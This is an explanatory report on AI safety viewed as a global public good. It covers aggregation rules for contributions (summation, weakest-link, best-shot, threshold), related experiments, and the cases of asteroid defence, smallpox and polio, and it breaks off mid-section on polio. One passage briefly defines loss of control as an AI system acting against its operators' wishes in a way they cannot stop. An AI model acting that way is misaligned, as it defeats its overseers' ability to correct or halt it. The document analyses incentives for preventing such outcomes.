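# AI safety as a global public good: how contributions combine and who has reason to contribute

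## What is a public good, and how do contributions to it combine?

A public good benefits everyone within its reach, including people who did nothing to provide it. Clean air and national defence are examples. Economists study such goods because a group may end up without one even when all its members want it. They call a public good global when its benefits reach most of the world, as with a stable climate or the end of an infectious disease. Several international statements in 2024 applied this idea to artificial intelligence (AI) and its safety, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) record in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

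How much of a public good the world gets depends on how separate contributions combine. A city's air quality depends on the total emissions of its drivers, for example, while a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Researchers disagree about which of these cases AI safety resembles, and the answer matters a good deal for who has to act.

### Four kinds of good

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one user's benefit leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from benefiting. Whiteside (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book on states' reasons to supply global public goods, gives the lighthouse as the classic example. A captain who steers by its light uses none of it up, and the keeper cannot hide it from a ship whose owner hasn't paid.

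Goods that lack one or both of these properties have names of their own. The examples below come from Blomquist and colleagues.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common-pool good: fish in the ocean |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

Fish in the open sea are a common-pool good because no one can keep boats out, and each fish one boat catches is no longer available to the others. A satellite network can serve one more subscriber with almost no loss to the others, but its operator can cut off anyone who does not pay.

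Few goods fit one category perfectly. Whether people can be excluded from a good depends on technology rather than logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. For example, broadcasters could hardly charge viewers for television sent over the air, but could easily charge them for cable. Many activities also benefit whoever pays for them as well as the public, and economists call these impure public goods. A country that sends peacekeepers to a war next door, for instance, helps calm the whole region and also keeps the fighting away from its own border. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations, recommends strengthening these private benefits to encourage countries to contribute, and cites NATO and UN peacekeeping as examples.

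The economic argument for public goods works for outcomes that nearly everyone recognises as a benefit. Anomaly (2009), in another review of *Why Cooperate?*, objects that Barrett applies the idea of a public good too broadly when he extends it to human rights and bans on genetic enhancement, because people around the world disagree about these things or have no opinion on them. Avoiding a catastrophe is clearly a benefit of the kind the argument needs, but a version of "safety" that one government defines to suit itself might not be.

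### Free-riding

A free rider benefits from a good and leaves others to provide it. Suppose that each driver in a city would gladly pay a little extra for a cleaner car if everyone else did too. Whatever the others do, one driver's payment changes the air too little to notice, but that driver bears the full cost. So each driver has reason to hold back, and the air stays dirty even though they would all rather pay and have clean air. What is in a group's interest is therefore not always in the interest of each member.

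David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that shared projects become harder to organise as the group grows. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each can see that the project ends if he drops out. A thousand neighbours will find it nearly impossible, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, built a general theory on this point and sorted groups by how much a single member matters. In a large, "latent" group, no one notices whether any one member contributes, so the good is not provided unless someone coerces the members or offers them a separate reward. An "intermediate" group is small enough for members to notice one another, and may or may not organise itself. A "privileged" group has at least one member who gains enough from the good to make providing it alone worthwhile. Olson presumed that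 a privileged group would get its good, though he allowed that it could fail for a time if every member able to provide it waited for another to do so. He also expected the burden to fall unevenly in small groups, and thought this might help explain why large countries seem to bear disproportionate shares of the costs of the United Nations and NATO.

Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that the great powers form a privileged group for AI safety, in which a state might enforce safety standards purely for its own benefit and protect everyone else as a by-product. But they warn that states acting separately could also push one another into a race and lose part of what they had gained.

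Within a country, the standard remedy is for the government to tax everyone and pay for the good itself, as it does with defence. A citizen who votes for the tax knows that the neighbours will have to pay it too. Nothing equivalent exists between states. According to a commentary on climate negotiations in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, the world has nearly two hundred nation states and no government above them. No one can tax a state for the benefit of the rest, and a state that dislikes a treaty can decline to sign it. Barrett (1999) concluded that an outcome that is best for all countries together may not last without a central authority.

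Companies do have governments above them, but until those governments act, companies face much the same incentive. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) applies this point to "robustness" in frontier AI, the most capable current systems. Being ready for failures benefits a great many people, but only a few developers would have to slow down, release their systems more narrowly or pay for emergency capacity that may sit idle.

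### Rules for combining contributions

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that adding up everyone's contributions is only one of several rules that can determine the amount of a public good. Economists had long assumed it was the only one. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the 1983 paper, calls such a rule a "social composition function". The more common name today is "aggregation technology", where "technology" means the rule that turns separate contributions into the amount available to all.

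The contributions of n people, firms or states are x₁, x₂, … xₙ, and X is the resulting amount of the good, which everyone enjoys.

| Rule | Amount available to all | Barrett's term |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Aggregate effort |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ) | Weakest link |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ) | Single best effort |
| Threshold | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ if that sum reaches T; otherwise X = 0 | – |

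The city's air follows summation, meaning that its quality depends on the total of all drivers' efforts. A gram of soot does the same harm whichever car it comes from, so one driver's effort can replace another's and no single driver is essential. The same holds for countries and the climate. Anomaly remarks that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their absence from an agreement to make much difference.

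Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island he named Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so everyone's protection equals the height of that dyke, and anyone who has built higher has wasted the extra effort. Similarly, a convoy travels at the speed of its slowest ship.

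The island has become the textbook case, but Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, identifies a flaw in it. An islander can build a dyke all the way round his own land, including the inland boundary. He then stays dry however careless his neighbour is, so the two have different amounts of protection, contrary to the weakest-link rule. Brooks imagines a square island split down the middle between two owners. The first to enclose his half builds three side-lengths of dyke. The second can use the existing inland wall, so he builds only two. Together they have built five, where a single ring round the coast would have taken four. The weakest-link rule therefore holds only when people cannot protect themselves separately, or when they have already committed themselves to a common defence. Anyone who calls a danger a weakest-link problem should check whether the parties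 could protect themselves separately.

Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. A group of walkers lost in the woods will get home as quickly as their best map reader can take them, and a second person who reads maps slightly less well adds nothing. Research can work like this when the largest effort makes a discovery that everyone can use.

A threshold good appears only if contributions reach a required level. Villagers digging a well get no water until the hole reaches the water table, however many hours they have put in. For the well, the total amount of digging has to reach the threshold, but a threshold can also apply to the smallest contribution. *All It Takes Is One* (2021), an experimental study, compares the two arrangements. A hard worker can make up for a lazy one when the total counts, but not when the smallest contribution does.

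In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) say that strict minimums and maximums are uncommon in world affairs, and they expect softer versions to be more useful. In a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most, the next smallest matters somewhat less, and so on. One example they suggest is controlling computer viruses across a network, where the least careful user has the most effect on overall safety but other users' precautions still help. Even Hirshleifer's island may be a weaker-link case if parts of it lie on higher ground. In a better-shot good, the largest contribution matters most, but smaller ones still add something. Their example is the polio vaccines of Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, since the world gained from having the second-best vaccine as well as the best.

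Hirshleifer's correction contains a neat way to write the range from minimum to sum. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is one, this is summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and all the others have zero, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest give the weaker-link cases, and by the same logic, weights that rise give the better-shot cases. Sandler also includes a weighted sum in which the weight depends on which country contributes, not on how its contribution ranks. Acid rain is an example, because the damage a tonne of pollution does depends on where it comes from.

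Barrett's classification also includes mutual restraint, for public goods that states supply by refraining from something. The research group AI Impacts (2016), which reproduced his scheme in an article on superintelligent AI, lists the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing as examples. Restraint needs no common budget, but each state gives up an advantage it might want, and enforcement is hard. Barrett has a separate category, coordination, for cases where countries need only do the same thing, such as measure time by the same standard. Mutual restraint describes what contributors do but doesn't specify how their restraint combines. Nuclear testing is a case of summation, because fallout adds up across all the countries that test. The taboo on using nuclear weapons looks closer to a weakest-link good, since a single use could end it.

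### When the leader's precautions decide

The rules above depend only on how much each actor contributes and, at most, a fixed weight for each actor. Some dangers also depend on how capable each actor is. For example, the safety of passengers on a bus depends mostly on how careful the driver is, whether the driver is the most careful person on board or the least.

When risk is leader-determined, everyone's safety depends on the precautions of whichever actor is ahead in capability, so X = x_L, where L is the leader. X equals the smallest contribution if the leader is the least careful actor and the largest if the leader is the most careful. In general it is neither, because capability, rather than the size of a contribution, determines which one counts. Only under this rule does everyone's safety drop at once when a reckless firm overtakes a careful one, even though no firm has changed its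 precautions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) contains a model along these lines. Two firms develop AI while a safety benchmark, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady pace that neither firm controls. Once the more advanced firm moves above the benchmark, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. The firm that is behind shares this risk even though it did not create it. The leader takes precautions by going more slowly, so the rule also overlaps with restraint.

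AI safety aims to prevent accidents, malicious misuse, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. How contributions combine is disputed because these dangers may not all follow the same rule. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system as a single best effort, like asteroid defence, and states' willingness not to seize the benefits for themselves as mutual restraint. But if any careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the weakest-link rule would apply. If only the most advanced developer could cause one, safety would depend on that developer's precautions.

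## How does the way contributions combine change the incentive to contribute?

A state deciding whether to pay for one more unit of a public good compares the unit's cost with the benefit the state would receive. That benefit depends on the aggregation technology, the rule by which contributions combine. An extra unit may benefit every state, or it may add nothing because another state has contributed too little or has already contributed more. The effect of the rule is easiest to see when the states and their costs stay the same and only the rule changes.

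### Three states under four rules

Suppose three identical states each get a benefit of 12X − X² from level X of a public good and pay 8 for each unit they contribute. A small increase in the good is worth 12 − 2X per unit to each state, so further increases are worth less as X rises. The relevant outcomes are Nash equilibria, in which no state can gain by changing only its own contribution.

Under summation, a state keeps contributing while its gain from another unit, 12 − 2X, exceeds the cost of 8, and stops when X reaches 2. It doesn't matter to the state who supplied the earlier units, so the three states supply 2 in total. But another unit would benefit all three, and their joint gain from it, 3 × (12 − 2X), stays above 8 until X reaches 14/3, or about 4.67. Because each state counts only its own third of the benefit, the group supplies less than half the amount that would be best for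 it. The theory doesn't determine how the states split the 2 units. If one state supplies both, it bears a cost of 16 for a benefit of 20 and nets 4, while each of the others nets 20.

Under the weakest-link rule, a state gains nothing by supplying more than the others. While the common level is 2 or less, it also loses by supplying less, because the protection it gives up is worth more than the 8 per unit it saves. The states therefore match one another, and any common level from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium. The best level for the group is 2. Raising the level by one unit now takes a unit from each of the three states, which costs 24 in total, and the combined benefit of another unit, 3 × (12 − 2X), falls to 24 when X is 2. Free-riding is impossible here, but the states still have to trust one another, because a state that supplies 2 while another supplies nothing loses 16. If its only options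 were 2 and nothing, a state would have to be at least 80 per cent sure that both of the others would supply 2 before it did the same.

Under best-shot, a state that expects nothing from the others will supply 2, for the same reason as under summation. The others then have no reason to contribute, because to make any difference, another state would have to supply more than 2 and pay for the whole amount itself. The provider nets 4 and the others net 20 each, so each state would much rather another paid. The best level is again 4.67, all from one state, since a second effort would only duplicate the first. But a state that supplied 4.67 would pay about 37.3 for a benefit of 34.2, which would leave it worse off than if the good did not exist, so it won't supply that much unless the others share the cost.

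For the threshold case, suppose instead that 4 units give each state a benefit of 20, that fewer give nothing, and that more add nothing. Reaching the threshold costs 32 and brings the group 60, but no state will pay 32 alone for a benefit of 20. If two states contribute nothing, the third does best to contribute nothing too, so contributing nothing is an equilibrium. Full provision is also an equilibrium. If the states split the cost equally, each pays about 10.7 and nets about 9.3, and a state that withdrew would save 10.7 but lose 20. Unequal shares work too, provided that no state pays more than 20. The threshold can't be reached without every contributor, so none is tempted to free-ride, at least while the states know exactly where the threshold lies.

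| Rule | Level the states reach | Best level | Joint net gain they reach | Best joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 2 | 4.67 | 44 | 65.3 |
| Weakest-link | Any common level from 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 to 12 | 12 |
| Best-shot | 2, from one state | 4.67 | 44 | 65.3 |
| Threshold | 4 or 0 | 4 | 28 or 0 | 28 |

The weakest-link states can reach their best level without any help, but they gain much less than the others. At a level of 2, their joint gain is 12, compared with 44 under summation, because each of the three states must provide every unit of protection itself.

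### Who pays when states differ

Hirshleifer (1983) compared the rules in general terms and found that the shortfall is considerably smaller under weakest-link than under summation, and larger under best-shot. In the example above, summation and best-shot give the same shortfall, but only because each unit costs a state 8 no matter how many it has already supplied. Suppose instead that supplying x units costs a state 2x², so that each unit costs more than the last. Under summation the three states supply 3.6 units in total, which is 73 per cent of the best level under that rule. Under best-shot one state supplies 2 units, which is 56 per cent of the best level under that rule. The shortfall is smaller under summation because all three states contribute their cheaper early units, whereas under best-shot one state has to supply the more expensive later units as well.

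Hirshleifer used the weakest-link result to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. He argued that when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty, the situation is close to the weakest-link rule, so people who would normally shirk have a selfish reason to do their part.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. In his model, actor i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. Its expected payoff is

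P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system works and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. An actor with a high ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, wants a more reliable system than an actor with a low one. Under summation and best-shot, the actor with the highest ratio does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, the actor with the lowest ratio sets the level for all.

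Under summation, the actor who does the work may not be the one who could do it most cheaply. Suppose one of the three states values the good twice as much as the others but has to pay 10 per unit rather than 8. It wants a level of 3.5 while the others still want only 2, so it supplies all 3.5 units at a cost of 35, although either of the others could have supplied them for 28.

Under the weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium is also the best outcome when states are identical, but it need not be when they differ. If one state's cost rises from 8 to 10 and nothing else changes, that state will supply only 1 unit. The other two would be willing to supply 2, but they stop at 1 as well. The best level for the group is now about 1.67, and the two lower-cost states would gain by paying the third to reach it.

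A larger group is more likely to include both an actor that can contribute very easily and one that finds it very hard. Varian therefore concludes that as more actors who differ in this way join, a system becomes more reliable under summation and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. If the actors are identical, adding more of them doesn't change the level they supply under summation or the best level they can sustain under the weakest-link rule. It does raise the best level under summation. With ten states in the example, that level would be 5.6, but the states would still supply 2 in total.

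Whether the actors move at the same time or in turn also matters. Under the weakest-link rule, taking turns solves the problem of trust, because the first state can supply 2 knowing that the others will do best to match it once they see this. Under summation, taking turns can lower the total. Suppose the keen state from the earlier example, which supplied 3.5, moves first. If it contributes nothing, its neighbours will supply 2 themselves. Its net gain rises from 24.5 to 40, and the total falls from 3.5 to 2. Varian advises anyone who wants the most reliable system to have the actor with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first.

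*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, an experimental test of Varian's theory, confirms that taking turns lowers the total contribution. But second players sometimes punished a first player who gave little by giving less than was in their own interest. As a result, first players gave more and lost the advantage of going first.

Varian also argues that under summation, a court can make the contributor who can most easily provide effort pay for the whole loss that a failure causes the others, so that this contributor weighs everyone's benefit. The court can even give the money to the victims. Full compensation removes their reason to make any effort, but this does no harm because their effort isn't needed. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's effort is needed, so full compensation would ruin the system. The court must instead set a standard of care and fine only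 those who fall below it. The standard also lets the actors know which of the many possible levels of effort to expect from one another.

### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested summation, weakest-link and best-shot public goods with pairs of players. They expected the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn, but players who submitted sealed bids at the same time only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

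A later experiment gives clearer evidence on best-shot games. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) had 126 students play 14 rounds with changing partners. One group played a best-shot game and another a summation game, both with partners choosing in turn. A third group played a summation game with partners choosing simultaneously. Investment units cost ten cents each, and in theory one partner in every game would buy all the units and the other none. In the two games with turns, the first player was predicted to buy nothing and earn $1.14, and the second to buy 8 units and earn $0.35.

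Over the last five rounds, 61 per cent of best-shot pairs reached exactly the outcome the theory predicted, compared with 17 per cent of summation pairs who took turns and 1 per cent of those who chose simultaneously. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness and the opportunities for it. Under summation, a first player who buys a few units makes the outcome more equal and leaves the partner better off. Under best-shot, a few units achieve nothing, and buying many just changes which player bears the cost. Best-shot pairs provided no less of the good in those rounds, averaging 7.3 units against 6.6 and 7.2 in the summation games, but the burden fell on one person much more often.

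Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, seem at first to contradict the good news about the weakest-link rule. They put 14 to 16 people in a group and had each of them choose an effort from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds. The players could not talk, and learned only the group's lowest effort after each round. Each player earned, in dollars,

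0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chose an effort of 7, each player earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31 per cent of players chose 7 in the first round and 2 per cent chose 1. But efforts soon fell towards 1, the worst of the seven equilibria.

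*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, describes a variation in which van Huyck and his colleagues removed the penalty for exceeding the lowest effort. The players quickly reached the best outcome, but their efforts collapsed again when the researchers restored the penalty. Other researchers have since reproduced the collapse with groups of 6 to 14.

The two sets of results are consistent because people can hold back for different reasons. A free rider holds back because others will provide the good anyway. Nobody can free ride in the weakest-link game, as Harrison and Hirshleifer expected. Players in the large groups held back because they feared that somebody else would, which would waste their own effort. This fear is easier to overcome in pairs, and a player who moves second has no reason for it. Van Huyck and colleagues found that two people who stayed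 together coordinated on the best outcome. When players got a new partner each round, their efforts showed little or no trend.

The larger the group, the more confident a player must be in each of the others to raise effort. Going from effort 1 to effort 2 costs ten cents and earns twenty cents only if everyone else does the same, so it is worthwhile on average only if the chance of that is better than half. With one partner, the player needs to think the partner only slightly more likely than not to cooperate. With fifteen others who choose independently, the player must be more than 95 per cent sure of each one. If each is 90 per cent likely to cooperate, the chance that all fifteen do is only about 21 per cent.

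Researchers disagree about how typical such failures are. The economist Colin Camerer concluded in 2003 that they are common, while Devetag and Ortmann think they are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They point out that a bigger prize for the best outcome, a lower cost of effort, more rounds and smaller steps between efforts all helped. In a two-person game with the same structure, one-way messages also reduced the failures, and two-way messages eliminated them. The collapse replicates well, so the disagreement is mostly about how often real groups are large, unable to move in small steps and unable to communicate, the last of which does not apply to states.

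Talking is useful partly because countries may not know one another's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, consider two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will look for them wherever the guard is weakest. Each country knows only its own costs. In the model, even the best equilibrium is then inefficient, because a country with low costs does less than it would like in case the other's costs turn out to be high. If both countries first announce their costs and then contribute the amount that suits the higher-cost country, neither gains by lying. Exaggerating its costs could leave a country with less protection than it wants, and understating them could make it pay for more than it wants. This works only if the countries can reveal their exact costs. If they can say only whether their situation is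 favourable, they will not be sincere.

Punishing the lowest contributor can do little to raise contributions under the weakest-link rule. Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, had 272 students play in teams of four under rules that rewarded the team's average, lowest or highest contribution. In some teams, the lowest contributor got no share of the reward. This threat soon brought contributions close to the maximum under the average and best-shot rules. It had much less effect under the weakest-link rule, because the lowest contribution still determined what the remaining members earned, and some of the top contributors gave up. Contributions rose a lot under this rule only when the remaining members also received the excluded person's share. Similarly, a country excluded from a club for carelessness may continue to endanger the club's members.

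### When one actor can partly make up for another

The results so far assume that a state cannot escape a careless neighbour. Brooks's islander can protect himself from one by walling off his own land. A shared ring takes less dyke than two separate enclosures, so the islanders cooperate partly to save on construction, whereas in the standard account the only gain comes from settling on the best of several equilibria. Whether cooperation is worthwhile for the islanders depends on how much each wants protection. If one hardly cares about the sea, it can be better for the other to wall himself off than for both to pay for a common dyke. If both care, a shared dyke can leave neither worse off, provided they divide the cost suitably.

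If each state in the three-state example had the same option, and could protect itself separately for 10 per unit, it would buy 1 unit and net 1, whatever the others did. A common level of zero would no longer be an equilibrium, and the states would have less to lose from a failure of trust. Cooperating at a level of 2 would still be better, since it nets each state 4.

Brooks doubts the other textbook examples too. Wartime convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, and the fast liner Queen Mary crossed most of the Atlantic without an escort. In the First World War, armies often lost part of a front without the whole line collapsing. These cases suggest that strict weakest-link goods are rarer than the textbooks imply, though they don't refute the theory.

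Arce and Sandler analyzed softer rules. In one of their weaker-link games, two countries each supply 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. One country can produce some benefit alone, but matching contributions produce more. The table shows the net payoffs, with country A's first.

| | B supplies 0 | B supplies 1 | B supplies 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A supplies 0** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| **A supplies 1** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 4.5, 2.5 |
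| **A supplies 2** | −0.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

Both countries would do well if each supplied 2. But either could then raise its payoff from 4 to 4.5 by cutting back to 1, so supplying 2 each is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibria where the countries choose definite amounts, one country supplies a single unit and the other free-rides. Under the strict weakest-link rule, cutting back would have hurt the country that did it. Cutting back does less damage under the softer rule, which makes it more tempting. But this result depends on how quickly the benefits diminish. In a second version, where a lone contribution achieves less and later ones achieve more, there are seven equilibria, including the one in which both countries supply 2.

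Arce and Sandler suggest that a leader or an international institution could improve on the free-riding outcome by giving each country separate instructions. In the game above, the institution picks at random among three plans: A supplies 1 and B supplies 2, A supplies 2 and B supplies 1, or both supply 2. It tells each country only its own part. A country told to supply 2 doesn't know whether the other will supply 1 or 2, and gains nothing by disobeying. Each country's average payoff is 3.67, more than even the free rider gets in equilibrium. But a country told to supply 2 would do exactly as well by supplying 1 or nothing, so a small extra cost would be enough to undo the scheme.

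A third country can make cooperation easier under the weaker-link rule. In Arce and Sandler's three-country version, new equilibria appear in which two countries supply 2 units each and the third supplies 1, and all three do far better than when one country supplies everything. Differences in cost can also help by settling who should go first. If country B's cost in the two-country game falls from 2 to 1, the equilibrium in which A supplies everything disappears.

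Free-riding is milder for better-shot goods than for strict best-shot goods. If one of two countries supplies 2 units, the other may supply 1 instead of nothing, because the smaller effort still adds something. In Arce and Sandler's three-country example, the total result is best when two countries supply 2 units each and the third supplies none. Arce and Sandler therefore recommend small clubs for better-shot goods, and cite peacekeeping, where the location of a crisis can determine which countries respond. For a weaker-link good, a club that leaves out the least careful country would miss the contribution that matters most.

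## Did asteroid defence and disease eradication go as the theory predicts?

Asteroid defence is economists' standard example of a best-shot good, and disease eradication is their standard example of a weakest-link good. The theory therefore predicts that one state will pay for asteroid defence while the others free-ride. For eradication, it predicts that no state can free-ride and that each will do its part if it trusts the others to do theirs.

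### Asteroid defence

In his commentary in Resources, Barrett imagined a massive asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. If nobody acted, humanity would almost certainly die out. One successful mission would save everyone, so any country able to launch it would gain far more than it spent. Barrett concluded that a single country would pay for the whole mission without a treaty, and that the only limit was whether engineers could stop the asteroid.

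Astronomers have never found such an asteroid, so this prediction remains untested. States have instead had to decide how much to spend on searching and preparing when the danger in any one year is tiny. *Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) estimates that asteroids over 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, hit Earth about once every 30,000 years on average, and those over a kilometre about once every 500,000 years.

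The United States pays for most of the search for asteroids. NASA funds the most important surveys, including those that use telescopes in Hawaii and Arizona. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (Econ Focus, 2015) explains that this fits the theory because wealthy countries have the most to lose from a strike and can best afford to act alone.

But the money came late. The budget for NASA's programme was about $4 million a year in the early 2000s and has since grown to about $200 million, according to *Day of Action Deep Prep*, a briefing from The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. In 2005 Congress told NASA to survey asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. Byers and Boley report that astronomers have found well over 90 per cent of asteroids larger than a kilometre, but only about 30 per cent of those between 140 metres and a kilometre.

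Larger asteroids are easier to see, which must explain part of this gap, but incentives may explain some of it too. A very large asteroid threatens every country, but a 140-metre one would probably land in the sea or in another country. The United States covers about 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, so it can expect a direct hit from an asteroid that size only about once in 1.5 million years. A single country therefore has the least reason to pay for defence against medium-sized asteroids, even though Barrett told Econ Focus that they are the much bigger risk because they are more common.

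Early detection matters because a deflection works by making the asteroid reach the Earth's orbit slightly early or late. To shift its path by one Earth radius, a mission must change its speed by roughly

Δv = 3.5 ÷ T centimetres per second

where T is the number of years before the collision. With 25 years' warning, 1.4 millimetres per second is enough. With one year's warning, the push has to be 25 times as large.

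In 2022 NASA showed that it could deliver such a push. Its DART spacecraft, weighing about 500 kilograms, hit the asteroid Dimorphos at about 6.6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is about 170 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Byers and Boley estimate that the crash changed Dimorphos's speed by around one millimetre per second, if the debris it threw up doubled the force of the impact. Telescopes on the ground easily detected the change in orbit. The same spacecraft would barely move an asteroid large enough to end humanity, because the change in speed is inversely proportional to the target's mass.

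The European Space Agency (ESA) was supposed to supply the other half of the experiment, a spacecraft to measure the result up close. But ministers rejected its budget at one point and the mission shrank to a minimum, as the Institute of International Relations' *Building Planetary Defense Governance* recounts. The spacecraft, Hera, launched in October 2024 and has now reached the two asteroids, four years after the crash, according to Greenwood's *First close-up look at asteroid NASA knocked off course* (2026).

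So one state has supplied most of the detection and a successful test, but no state has a defence ready for use. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense* notes that no nation keeps a rocket on alert for a rapid deflection mission.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 partially tested the system. According to NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, a NASA-funded telescope spotted it in December 2024, and its small chance of hitting the Earth grew until further calculations ruled out a threat. Detection worked, but no state had to decide whether to pay for a deflection. Despite the scare, the Trump administration soon proposed cutting NASA's science programmes, which include planetary defence, by 47 per cent, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*.

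Two international groups coordinate asteroid defence. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories that track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group advises states on missions. The advisory group decides by consensus, so a single member could hold up its recommendations, as the Outer Space Institute warns in a planning document for asteroid exercises. Byers and Boley add that states have not agreed on who would make the final decision or what should happen if a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoed a mission.

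Asteroid defence needs more coordination than a pure best-shot good, for which an extra effort could never hurt anyone. If a mission moves an asteroid but not far enough to miss Earth, the asteroid hits a different place. *To Deflect Killer Asteroids, Humanity Must Work Together* gives the example of one heading for the north Atlantic. Russia or China might want to push it west, while the United States and Canada might prefer east. States may also not want any one country to launch nuclear explosives, which a 2007 NASA report rated 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives it analysed. Barrett's argument explains why somebody would be willing to pay for a mission, but others might still object to it.

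### Smallpox

Governments can either control a disease or eradicate it. Control keeps infections down in one place and requires vaccination indefinitely. Eradication stops transmission everywhere, after which vaccination can end. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, argues that the two create opposite incentives. When one country controls a disease better, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to vaccinate, so control encourages free-riding. With eradication, a country has more reason to eliminate the disease at home once all the others have done so, because its own success will then end the disease everywhere.

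Even so, the last country may not find it worthwhile to stop transmission. Suppose that doing so would cost it $30 million and save it $20 million, while saving the rest of the world $500 million. It would not act for its own benefit, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, cannot force it to. The other countries would be better off paying the cost themselves.

WHO's members voted unanimously for smallpox eradication in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, but provided little money. About 30 countries stopped transmission over the next seven years, but the disease persisted in Brazil, Indonesia, the Indian subcontinent and most of sub-Saharan Africa. In 1967 the members approved an intensified programme with a budget of $2.4 million a year. The vote passed by a very narrow margin, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson's *Control and Eradication*. Health workers looked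 for new cases, isolated each patient and vaccinated the people around them. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* notes that the virus had no animal host and that a single dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. Patients also had a rash that anyone could learn to recognise.

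Miller and colleagues put international spending at $98 million and spending by the affected countries at about $200 million. The world then saved about $1.4 billion every year. Developing countries received three-quarters of this, mainly because their people no longer fell ill. Rich countries benefited mainly because they could stop vaccinating. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, the future savings come to about 159 times the total cost.

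The United States alone saved about $150 million a year from smallpox eradication. Barrett valued this saving at around $5 billion in total, 50 times the entire international cost of the programme, so the country had good reason to cover that cost even if nobody else contributed. In theory, funding should therefore have been easy to find, but donors gave little, and the programme met its needs only after other countries, especially Sweden, stepped in. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concluded that the effort "very nearly failed".

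One of Barrett's explanations is that the United States may have held back because it hoped others would contribute and thought that countries sharing the benefits should share the costs. Olson allowed for this kind of delay in a privileged group. Barrett's other explanation is that the savings were spread thinly across each country's population, so nobody opposed eradication but nobody lobbied hard for it. The standard models leave this out because they treat a state as a single actor that adds up its costs and benefits.

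In the models, a low contribution is also a choice, but the weakest links in smallpox eradication needed better organisation more than a better incentive. India began its own programme a month after the 1959 vote. Success would have been worth far more to India than it cost, but the programme failed, largely for administrative reasons. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that Donald Henderson, who led the WHO campaign, said most affected countries eventually succeeded while spending little more than they already spent on controlling the disease.

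### Why polio has persisted

In 1988 WHO's members voted to eradicate polio, which was meant to take 12 years. By 2003 the campaign had cut cases of paralysis from about 1,000 a day to fewer than four, and the number of countries with endemic polio from 125 to six. Then a local government became the weakest link, when leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs, and withdrew from a national vaccination day. Miller and colleagues record that polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it, and that health workers had to run special campaigns across an area with more than 300 million people.

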